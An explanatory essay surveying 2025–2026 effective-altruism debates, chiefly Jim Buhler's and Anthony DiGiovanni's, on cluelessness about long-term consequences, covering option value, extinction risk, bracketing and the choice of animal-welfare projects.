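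Tomasik suggests looking for strategies that worked well for people who were unaware of a lot. An altruist in 1800 could not have foreseen the modern world, but could have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone were worth promoting. Tomasik thinks these may still be among our best options.

Buhler doubts that we know how well they worked even up to the present. DiGiovanni had pointed out that reflection on utopian ideas may have contributed to the atrocities of the twentieth century, and that stable civilisation made factory farming possible. Even if the altruist of 1800 did more good than harm by 2025, most of the consequences are still to come. Buhler grants that we are better placed to judge than people were in 1800, but he compares this to being better placed to swim to Greenland from the southern tip of Argentina than from Antarctica.

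Buhler admits he has no proof that evidence from the past could never be strong enough, but he puts the burden of proof on longtermists. That seems fair when someone recommends a project because of its effects on the far future. But putting the burden of proof there doesn't show that the track record is worthless as evidence, since we have more reason to trust a strategy that has worked under many different kinds of ignorance than one that has never been tried.

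### Keeping options open

If nobody can estimate the catchall's value, longtermists need a project that does more good than harm whatever that value is. Buhler thinks their best candidate is preserving option value, the value of keeping choices open for later people. Extinction is permanent, but if humanity survives, later people may learn whether its future is worth having and act accordingly.

In March 2025 Buhler set out three assumptions that this argument needs:

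1. Future decision-makers will be more confident than we are about whether reducing extinction risk in their time is good or bad.
2. They will be right.
3. If they find that it is good, the benefit of our having kept humanity alive is greater than the harm we would have done in the case where they find that it is bad.

The third assumption has to take account of whether people who conclude that survival was a mistake could undo it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises a problem here. The people living in a terrible future are very unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully and agree to end it. A short formula shows why this matters. Let q be the probability that the future turns out well, with value G, and let the alternative be a future with value −B. If people in a bad future manage to stop it with probability s, before it has done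 much harm, survival is worth about

q × G − (1 − q) × (1 − s) × B.

If s were 1, the second term would disappear and survival would look like a safe bet. But s is likely to be lowest in the futures where B is greatest.

In the October essay, Buhler reduces the assumptions to two: that future people will improve the long-term future, and that the improvement will make up for any harm we do by keeping the options open. For example, we might prevent an AI takeover that would have led to a much better future. Buhler claims only that longtermists have not shown this risk to be small enough to ignore, not that it is likely.

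On 1 January 2026, a reader using the name 12345 defended option value in a comment on the March post. The reader distinguished between whether we can lower the probability of extinction, which evidence can help to answer, and whether lowering it is good. The reader conceded that the second question takes a judgment call, but said it is not an evenly balanced one, because we can correct our mistakes only if we survive. This was meant as a claim about preserving people's ability to solve problems, not about total welfare across cosmic history. The reader also argued that civilisation would collapse if everyone accepted cluelessness, so we need some principle to escape the paralysis, and preserving options is a reasonable one.

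Buhler answered the next day that the option-value argument still depends on a claim about total welfare, because preserving options is good for all sentient beings only if people eventually use them to make things better. Someone could value the existence of agents from Earth for its own sake, but they would have to explain why that isn't arbitrary, and most effective altruists want to reduce extinction risk for a different reason. As for the paralysis, Buhler tentatively preferred to set long-term effects aside and help animals in the near term. Buhler added that someone who accepted the premises of the option-value argument would not be clueless, so they would not be paralysed in the first place.

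I think Buhler is right about the asymmetry. The permanence of a loss is a reason to avoid it if we expect the thing lost to be good or its future owners to use it well, but these are the points in dispute. The reader's distinction between the two questions is still useful, because Buhler objects to the longtermist answer to each.

### Two kinds of robustness

DiGiovanni drew a similar distinction, building on unpublished work by Anni Leskelä. Preserving options is outcome-robust if having more options tends to lead to better futures, once we include the consequences we don't know about. A particular project is implementation-robust if it preserves options, including through its unknown effects. A longtermist needs to know the signs of both factors in the formula Δp × (S − R). Outcome robustness concerns the sign of S − R, and implementation robustness concerns the sign of Δp, the amount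 by which the project lowers the risk.

Buhler says less about the second kind, relying mainly on the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Simon Friederich, who question whether popular projects for reducing existential risk lower it more than they raise it. A project might prevent a small disaster that would have taught people to avoid a bigger one, draw attention to a dangerous technology, hinder the developers who care most about safety, or reduce one risk while increasing another. Greaves and MacAskill consider it "overly pessimistic" to insist that work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. But Buhler needs only the weaker claim that we can't tell which is more likely, because then the sign of Δp is unknown.

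### How doubt spreads to other projects

Greaves and MacAskill have a fallback argument for people who doubt that human survival is good. Some events would fix the course of civilisation without ending it, such as the creation of a permanent totalitarian regime or of advanced AI with bad aims. Civilisation would last a long time whether or not such an event happened, so we can try to make it better even if we think its existence is bad overall.

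Buhler replies that anything that makes such a lock-in less likely surely also has a substantial effect on the likelihood of existential catastrophe, and that if we don't know whether that effect is good, we don't know whether the whole project is good. Suppose that preventing a lock-in has a direct benefit of +10 and also lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that S − R lies anywhere between −50,000 and +50,000. The side effect is then worth between −50 and +50, and the whole project between −40 and +60. If the project changes the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the side effect is worth between −5 and +5, and the whole project between +5 and +15, so it is good either way. Buhler's conclusion therefore depends on the size of the side effect, which he says is substantial but does not estimate.

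Another fallback is to help later generations decide, by doing research or saving money for them. Buhler asks why someone who has no idea whether it is good for our descendants to exist would think it good to give them more power. The two questions are less closely connected than Buhler implies, since I might doubt that a company should exist and still prefer it to have well-informed directors. But knowledge and money also let people do more of whatever they were going to do, so Buhler has a reason for doubt unless we can make our descendants wiser without making them much more powerful.

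*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a reply to DiGiovanni's sequence, challenges the same step as it applies to our own learning. It argues that it would be strange if trying to become less clueless were no better than acting at random. DiGiovanni had suggested that thinking about which projects are robust might lead someone to attempt a worse project than they otherwise would have. The reply accepts that learning has costs and can go wrong, and that new information can even make an imprecise credence wider. But it questions why these problems should be so much worse for someone who wants to help everyone than for people with other goals, who seem able to learn useful things. Buhler would probably answer that people with other goals find out whether their learning helped. That is a reason to expect learning about the far future to be less reliable, but not to expect it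 to do as much harm as good.

Yamada, who had written an essay on a related form of longtermism, also defended discovery in a discussion of determinative unawareness. Yamada called it "a prudent direction" for anyone who still thinks the long term deserves effort, but conceded that it does not solve the problem, because we can never know for certain whether improving our understanding of the future is good overall.

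### The record of reversed verdicts

Buhler's other reason for doubting that any project is robust is that longtermists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reverse whether an action seems to do more good than harm. He argues that we should therefore expect more such discoveries, and cites Greaves and MacAskill's medieval longtermists in support.

Ben West tested the claim in the July 2026 question session by asking DiGiovanni for the clearest example of a reversal, where people had been confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad. Saving the life of a child who turns out to be Hitler would not count, because that is simple cluelessness.

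DiGiovanni thought this standard was too demanding. If very uncertain people switch from leaning one way to leaning the other, that is already some evidence that their first verdict was not robust. He offered the small animal replacement problem as a possible example that did meet West's standard. Many people who cared about animals thought it clearly good to persuade others to eat less beef. But people who give up beef may eat more chicken or fish, and it takes far more of these animals to produce the same amount of meat.

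West replied that this was a known risk whose size people had misjudged. West remembered talking about it at one of their first effective altruism conferences, and thought they had come across it in a 2007 post by Tomasik. The same was true of the worry that warning about a danger can attract people to it, which Nick Bostrom had named an "attention hazard" in 2011. In West's experience, effective altruists used to talk a lot about undiscovered considerations, but by 2026 they mostly discussed more precise versions of ideas from 2016.

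DiGiovanni answered that many of these were cases of coarse awareness. People had a rough idea that something might go wrong, but gave it too little weight because they did not know specifically how. This is plausible, but it makes the historical argument harder to test, since we can describe almost any underestimated risk as coarsely grasped. The beef example is also about animals alive now or soon, whom Buhler thinks we can reliably help, and we found the mistake by counting animals. It shows that we can correct a verdict that turns out to be wrong, which is less discouraging than Buhler's argument requires.

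Another participant, mal_graham, thought that effective altruism was too young to provide the right examples and suggested looking back a thousand years. Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder while looking for a way to live forever, and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. West doubted that such examples were as strong as they look, because studies of historical persistence generally find weaker effects than expected. But he agreed that a shortage of past reversals does not rule out future ones. The gunpowder case shows that people can fail to foresee enormous consequences, but it counts as a reversal only if the world is worse because the alchemists found gunpowder when they did, and mal_graham acknowledged that someone would probably have found it eventually.

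### Evidence that would change the verdict

Neither Buhler nor DiGiovanni thinks we must always remain clueless. DiGiovanni told West that enough information and careful reasoning could in principle solve the problem without anyone observing the far future, although this would require a theory that covers an extremely complicated web of causes. Buhler recommends working out what sort of evidence would be strong enough, and gives one hypothetical example.

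Suppose we discovered that civilisations that would do more harm than good over their lifespan tend to die out before they industrialise. Since ours has already industrialised, it would probably do more good than harm. The argument would hold however little we knew about the future, because this filter would select civilisations by their total effects, including those nobody had thought of.

An invented example illustrates how such evidence differs from a mild extra reason. Someone might have a credence of anywhere from 30% to 70% that our civilisation will do more good than harm. If beneficial civilisations were 50 times as likely as harmful ones to reach an industrial age, learning this would raise the range to about 96–99%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, the range would become about 34–74%, leaving the person almost as clueless as before.

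It is hard to see how we could make such a discovery. A civilisation can't die out early because of harm it would have done later, so the filter would have to work through some early trait that also leads to later harm, such as a tendency towards violence. We know of only one civilisation that has reached an industrial age, and we haven't seen how it ends. Buhler also notes that the discovery would settle only outcome robustness. We would need another discovery to show that a particular project lowers the risk of extinction, and Buhler could not think of a convincing example.

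The filter would also apply to any civilisation that might replace us. Aliens able to reach our part of the universe would have passed through their own industrial age, so we would have the same reason to expect good things of them. The discovery would therefore raise our estimate of R as well as S. We would learn that humanity's survival is probably better than an empty universe, but we still wouldn't know whether it is better than aliens taking our place.

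## What Buhler concludes for priorities, 2025 to 2026

### Suffering-focused views

People with suffering-focused views may seem better placed than Buhler to judge whether human survival is good. Suppose our descendants settle many planets, where 99% of beings live very well and 1% are in constant agony. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would probably welcome this future, but someone who gives suffering much more weight may prefer an empty universe, and so regard reducing extinction risk as harmful. The usual advice to people with such views is to work against s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, rather than to hasten extinction.

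Buhler distinguished this pessimism from cluelessness in November 2024. MountainPath (2024), in *Reducing x-risk might be actively harmful*, described losing confidence in extinction-risk reduction and thinking of donating to a range of causes instead. Buhler suspected that a conversation between them at an online conference had prompted the post, and replied that it mixed three separate doubts:

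- Suffering-focused ethics may imply that preventing extinction is bad.
- Cluelessness is a separate reason for doubt, and people who reject suffering-focused ethics should be no less clueless.
- Extinction risk may not be unusually high today, or we may be unable to lower it for long. This would make the work less valuable than other causes, but not harmful.

Buhler thought that people with suffering-focused views might have good reason to believe, at least weakly, that survival is bad by their standards, because more beings tend to mean more suffering. But he was quite uncertain about this, and had some sympathy for the idea that they should be as clueless as everyone else. The alien counterfactual shows why they might be. Suppose only suffering counts and our future would contain 100 units of it, so S is −100. If nothing replaces us, R is 0 and survival is worth −100. If another civilisation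 might take our place and cause anywhere from 0 to 200 units, R is between −200 and 0, and survival is worth anywhere from −100 to +100.

Agnosticism also gives no support to anyone who wants to raise the risk of extinction, because a person who can't tell whether survival is good has no more reason to work against it than for it. In a comment on the same post, titotal asked people not to plot humanity's destruction based on their own rough moral calculations, since the other eight billion people might want a say.

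### Work against vast suffering

Someone with a suffering-focused view could ignore extinction and try to prevent s-risks directly. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2025) examines one way to do this, by reducing the power of sadists. Buhler wrote the post in September 2024 and published it a year later, warning that it might not reflect his current views. He defines sadism as wanting more suffering for its own sake, including wanting people to suffer because they supposedly deserve it.

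It seems very unlikely that anyone would create astronomical suffering out of sadism, so the first difficulty is that research and campaigns about the danger might do more to spread the idea than to prevent the suffering. In DiGiovanni's terms, the project might not be implementation-robust.

Reducing sadism might not be outcome-robust either. Sadists may have other traits that make a civilisation less likely to survive and keep control of its future. If so, reducing sadism would lead to a larger number of powerful agents, who might come into conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation has a 50% chance of lasting long enough to settle space and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing astronomical suffering, so the overall risk is 5%. If a campaign against sadism cuts the 10% to 9% but raises the 50% to 60%, the overall risk goes up to 5.4%. Such a campaign might also weaken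 spite (the desire to frustrate other agents' preferences), which can protect people from bullies.

The post extends the doubt about human survival to opposing sadism, a project that many people with suffering-focused views would consider obviously good. Buhler doesn't conclude that opposing sadism is harmful, but he asks for evidence, for example on whether sadism became more or less common in the past once people knew about it.

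### Giving up maximisation: bracketing

In the October 2025 essay, Buhler argued that determinative unawareness forces longtermists to give up one of two principles. One is impartial consequentialism, which judges actions by their total consequences for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. The other is that we should choose the action with the highest expected value. If we count everyone, the expected values become too uncertain to compare, so the two principles together give no guidance. Buhler thought that finding a satisfactory way to stop maximising expected value or stop being fully impartial should be the top priority of academic research on longtermism.

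Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose bracketing as an alternative to maximisation. This decision rule sets aside the consequences about which we are clueless and compares actions by the rest. Imagine a donation that brings relief worth +10 to patients now and has far-future effects worth anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000. Its total value lies between −990 and +1,010, so we can't say whether it does more good than harm. If we bracket the far future, only the +10 remains, and we should donate. Bracketing doesn't assume that the far-future effects cancel out, so the total is still unknown.

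In the authors' preferred version, we look for groups of beneficiaries for whom we can tell whether the action is good or bad overall, and to which we can't add anyone else without losing that verdict. We act if the action is good for every such group, so the result depends on how we divide up the consequences. Suppose the far-future effects in the example fall on two sets of people, one that gains between 5 and 1,005 and another that loses between 5 and 1,005. Their combined total still ranges from −1,000 to +1,000.

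| How we divide the consequences | Largest groups with a clear verdict | What we should do |
|---|---|---|
| Patients now; everyone later | Patients: +10 | Donate |
| Patients now; later winners; later losers | Patients and winners: +15 to +1,015. Losers: −1,005 to −5 | No verdict |

We can't combine the patients with the losers, because their total would range from −995 to +5. So the action is good for one group and bad for the other, and we have no overall verdict.

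DiGiovanni argues that the way of dividing consequences that has the best moral justification leads to this kind of conflict. Dividing them by place and time would give more guidance, since we can rarely identify a particular place in the far future that an action makes better or worse in expectation. But Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the paper, accepts that places and times don't seem to matter morally in themselves, although they may be the best units available.

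Buhler tested this option on an imaginary sniper called Emily. If she fires, her shoulder may hurt, and the bullet will hit either a terrorist or a child, but she is clueless about which. If we bracket what happens where the bullet lands, only her shoulder is left, so she shouldn't fire. Buhler didn't find this more convincing than considering only the child or only the terrorist. He then imagined a crystal ball that shows Emily a prison cell in Argentina, which will be empty if she fires and full of starving people if she doesn't. Dividing consequences by place and time would now favour firing, just because she happened to see that cell and not one of the many other places her choice would affect. The example counts against basing decisions on whatever effects we happen to know about, but it is a weaker objection to helping patients or animals, where we know about the effects because we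 set out to produce them.

Bracketing can also rank three actions in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone with these preferences might pay for a series of swaps and end up back where they started with less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of the rule to sequences of choices avoids this problem. They conclude that bracketing favours helping people and animals in the near term over longtermism.

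Some longtermists might want to bracket only the strangest effects, such as influence on parts of the universe that we can't causally reach. Buhler agrees with Clifton that they would have to explain why they don't bracket ordinary long-term effects too.

### Giving up full impartiality

The other possibility is to care about only some of the consequences. Buhler uses "bounded longtermism" to mean concern for the long-term future that is limited in this way, for example by not counting effects after a certain number of years.

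Vinding (2025), in *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, develops a related idea, though he doubts that we are completely clueless. Someone might have 95% confidence in unrestricted consequentialism and 5% in a version that counts only the consequences we can realistically assess. If the unrestricted view gives no guidance, it gives no reason to reject the other view's recommendations, so the person should follow them. In one of Vinding's models, almost all the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years, or within the next 10,000 in another model that allows for expansion into space. Vinding supports the idea with the example of an emergency in which we could easily relieve intense suffering in front of us. Helping seems right even if we can't foresee the long-run results, and he thinks the reason for helping extends to less immediate effects that we can still assess.

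A commenter replied that different limits may give opposite answers. A gift to the Humane Slaughter Association might help farmed animals at first but eventually make meat from larger animals more expensive, which could increase suffering among wild animals. We should donate if we stop counting effects before that happens, but perhaps not if we stop later. Vinding answered that the approach doesn't depend on discounting the future. The commenter said that any other limit would also need a justification.

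Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (August 2025) offers a justification that doesn't depend on consequences alone. On this view, a general whose soldiers are torturing people should stop them because a compassionate person would, whatever the long-term effects. Vinding thinks this approach can also support effective charity, since saving 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive is more compassionate than saving 10.

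The chicken example raises a problem, though, because to prefer 1,000 to 10 we have to compare consequences, and then we need to know which other consequences to include. A judge in the essay contest that Tremlett and Aldred (2026) launched in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* made a similar point: any plausible moral view must prefer saving two drowning children to saving one, other things being equal, and must do so without reintroducing cluelessness. Vinding could reply that compassion is a response to the suffering we know about. That seems a good reason to help the chickens, but we can't use it to judge whether humanity's survival would be good.

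Buhler has two objections to restricting our concern to some consequences. First, impartial consequentialism was attractive because it ruled out arbitrary favouritism, so favouring some consequences to avoid arbitrary estimates is unsatisfying. Second, a limit may not help, because unknown outcomes could determine whether an action is good even over a shorter period. Someone who counts only the next 700 years still has to consider most of the questions on Buhler's list about extinction, including what will happen to farmed animals and whether digital minds can suffer.

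### Setting aside whole moral views

In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, DiGiovanni (2025) applies bracketing to moral views instead of consequences. A view here is a moral theory together with principles about what to believe and how to decide. His first example is kicking a puppy, which might shock an onlooker into working harder to prevent human extinction. If we are clueless about the effects of that work, impartial consequentialism gives us no reason not to kick the puppy.

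Taking a weighted average of the views we find plausible doesn't solve this. Suppose we give 60% weight to a view on which kicking the puppy is worth anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000, and 40% to a view on which it is worth −10. The average runs from −604 to +596, so our cluelessness under the first view leaves us clueless overall. Under metanormative bracketing, we set aside the view that gives no guidance and follow the other, so we don't kick the puppy. If several views remain, we still account for the weight we give each one and the stakes it implies. Vinding's 95/5 example relies on a simpler version of the same idea.

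Buhler worries that the answer may depend on how we separate one view from another. In an example from the discussion of DiGiovanni's post, two people have the same beliefs about a project that would help animals in the near term. Antonia groups all her longtermist views together. As a group they give no overall guidance, so she sets them aside and supports the project for its near-term benefits. Nuutti separates out one longtermist view that counts against the project and puts everything else in a second group. That group gives no overall guidance, so he sets it aside and opposes the project. DiGiovanni can say that Nuutti's second group is not really a moral view, since nothing connects its members. This seems right about Nuutti, but other cases will be harder.

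Buhler also questioned why we may set aside moral views but not factual hypotheses. If we are unsure whether our actions will have important long-term effects or the world will end in 100 years, DiGiovanni's rule doesn't let us ignore the first possibility just because it leaves us clueless. Buhler found this difference somewhat arbitrary, and DiGiovanni agreed that it was fair to be suspicious of it. In his October essay, Buhler adds that longtermists could use the same method to justify following their intuitions, if they gave enough weight to a view on which those intuitions are trustworthy. DiGiovanni thinks the method probably favours near-term work, but he isn't confident.

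### What Buhler tentatively favours

On 2 January 2026, Buhler wrote that he had no idea whether reducing the agony of animals we can reliably help in the near term is good once we include its long-term effects. He still found it "far more justifiable" than reducing extinction risk and leaving future people to decide what to do. He saw good reasons, unrelated to longtermism, to reduce animal suffering rather than increase it.

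So Buhler doesn't claim that animal work makes the whole future better, and given the objections above, he can't present bracketing as a proven justification for it either. It is the option he finds least arbitrary. He took a similar position in March 2026, during an EA Forum debate on whether artificial general intelligence that goes well for humans would also go well for animals. He voted "0% agree", meaning nobody should assume it would. He was agnostic about whether animals would be worse off, and thought our choice of causes should not depend on either assumption.

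Buhler rejects the argument that we lose nothing by ignoring cluelessness. On that argument, if we are clueless, it makes no difference what we do, and if we aren't, acting as though we were would waste a chance to help enormous numbers of future beings. Buhler replies that we might be clueless about the far future and still have good reasons to relieve suffering now, look after the people we love or act virtuously. His example is cluster headache, one of the most painful conditions known. It affects millions of people whom we seem able to help, and whom we would fail if we spent our resources on extinction risk instead.

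This shows that we may lose something by ignoring cluelessness, but not that the loss is larger than what longtermists hope to gain. They could answer that even a small chance of benefiting the far future is worth more. Buhler says only that the loss "may be greater", and notes that it isn't clear whether we can compare the stakes.

### Cluelessness about animals in the near term

We may not know whether work for animals does more good than harm even in the near term. DiGiovanni (2025), in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, gives the example of a campaign to improve conditions for chickens. It might reduce each chicken's suffering by 5% to 30%. But if chicken becomes more expensive, people may eat more fish and shrimp, which could add suffering equal to 0.5% to 25% of what the chickens experience now. Relative to the chickens' current suffering, the net effect could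 be anything from a 29.5% reduction to a 20% increase.

Bracketing the far future doesn't remove this problem, because we have as much reason to consider the fish as the chickens. DiGiovanni makes the same distinction about stunning fish before slaughter. We can set aside the speculation that more humane slaughter will make society complacent and lead to the mistreatment of digital minds, since it might equally make people care about more kinds of beings. But we still have to consider that workers may botch the stunning often enough to cause the fish more pain.

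Spotlighting, which means considering only the animals we are trying to help, would avoid the difficulty, but Buhler doubts that animal advocates really do this. Someone who cared only about farmed animals would want fewer meat-eaters and might even welcome a higher risk of extinction. Advocates don't, because they care about effects on others too.

Estimates that try to include everything can be very unstable. Vasco Grilo, who analyses the cost-effectiveness of animal charities, includes the effects of farming on tiny soil animals such as nematodes in his estimates. Buhler observed in a comment that Grilo's best guess about a shrimp charity's overall effect had apparently gone from good to bad and back within six months.

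DiGiovanni recommends projects that still look good under any reasonable set of estimates, after we account for the predictable ways they could backfire and for things we haven't thought of. Their benefits should come soon, through a process we understand, and we should be able to check the results and stop if necessary. He suggests, for example, that preventing the construction of new factory farms may be better than a somewhat cheaper welfare reform, because a reform can injure animals in unexpected ways, while animals that are never born on a factory farm can't suffer there. But blocking a farm in one place might lead to more imports from another.

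### The search for safer projects

In *Jim Buhler's Quick takes*, Buhler (2025) posted a research agenda on 19 November that begins with this problem. It asks which ways of helping animals are least likely to backfire and are also acceptable to people with different moral views. The safest would have little effect on ecosystems, wouldn't lead consumers to switch to other animal products and wouldn't free up other donors' money for riskier work. Buying beef might reduce the number of wild animals, but wouldn't qualify because too many people would object.

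Buhler's example of a project that might qualify is developing alternatives to the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. He says it would deserve serious attention if research showed that it was safe, but he doesn't claim that it is. Fewer rodents would live and die as snake food, and the change probably wouldn't affect what people eat. But a replacement made from fish or insects could harm more animals than it spared.

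Other items on the agenda include how agriculture affects the number of soil animals, how saving human lives affects farmed and wild animals, how to compare the interests of different species, and how to stop people from taking wild ecosystems to other planets. Buhler also asks how researchers can discuss nematodes without damaging the credibility of other work for animals.

The safest projects may do much less good than riskier ones appear to do, and Buhler is unsure how to choose between them. In a 2026 comment, he imagined a friend who buys and resells goods. She offers either $1, or $20 plus a share of her profits or losses for the month. That share could be anything from −$1,000 to +$1,000, and we have no idea what to expect from it. If we bracket the share, we should take the second offer because $20 is more than $1. But the second offer could be worth anything from −$980 to +$1,020,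 whereas the $1 is certain. Buhler felt conflicted and asked others what they would do.

By 18 June 2026 he had added this question to the agenda's list of problems with both kinds of bracketing, along with the objection that they violate the sure-thing principle. On this principle, if we would choose an option whichever way some uncertain matter turned out, we should choose it before finding out. On 19 June, Tremlett and Aldred announced a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive criticism of DiGiovanni's argument or a new solution at least as promising as bracketing.
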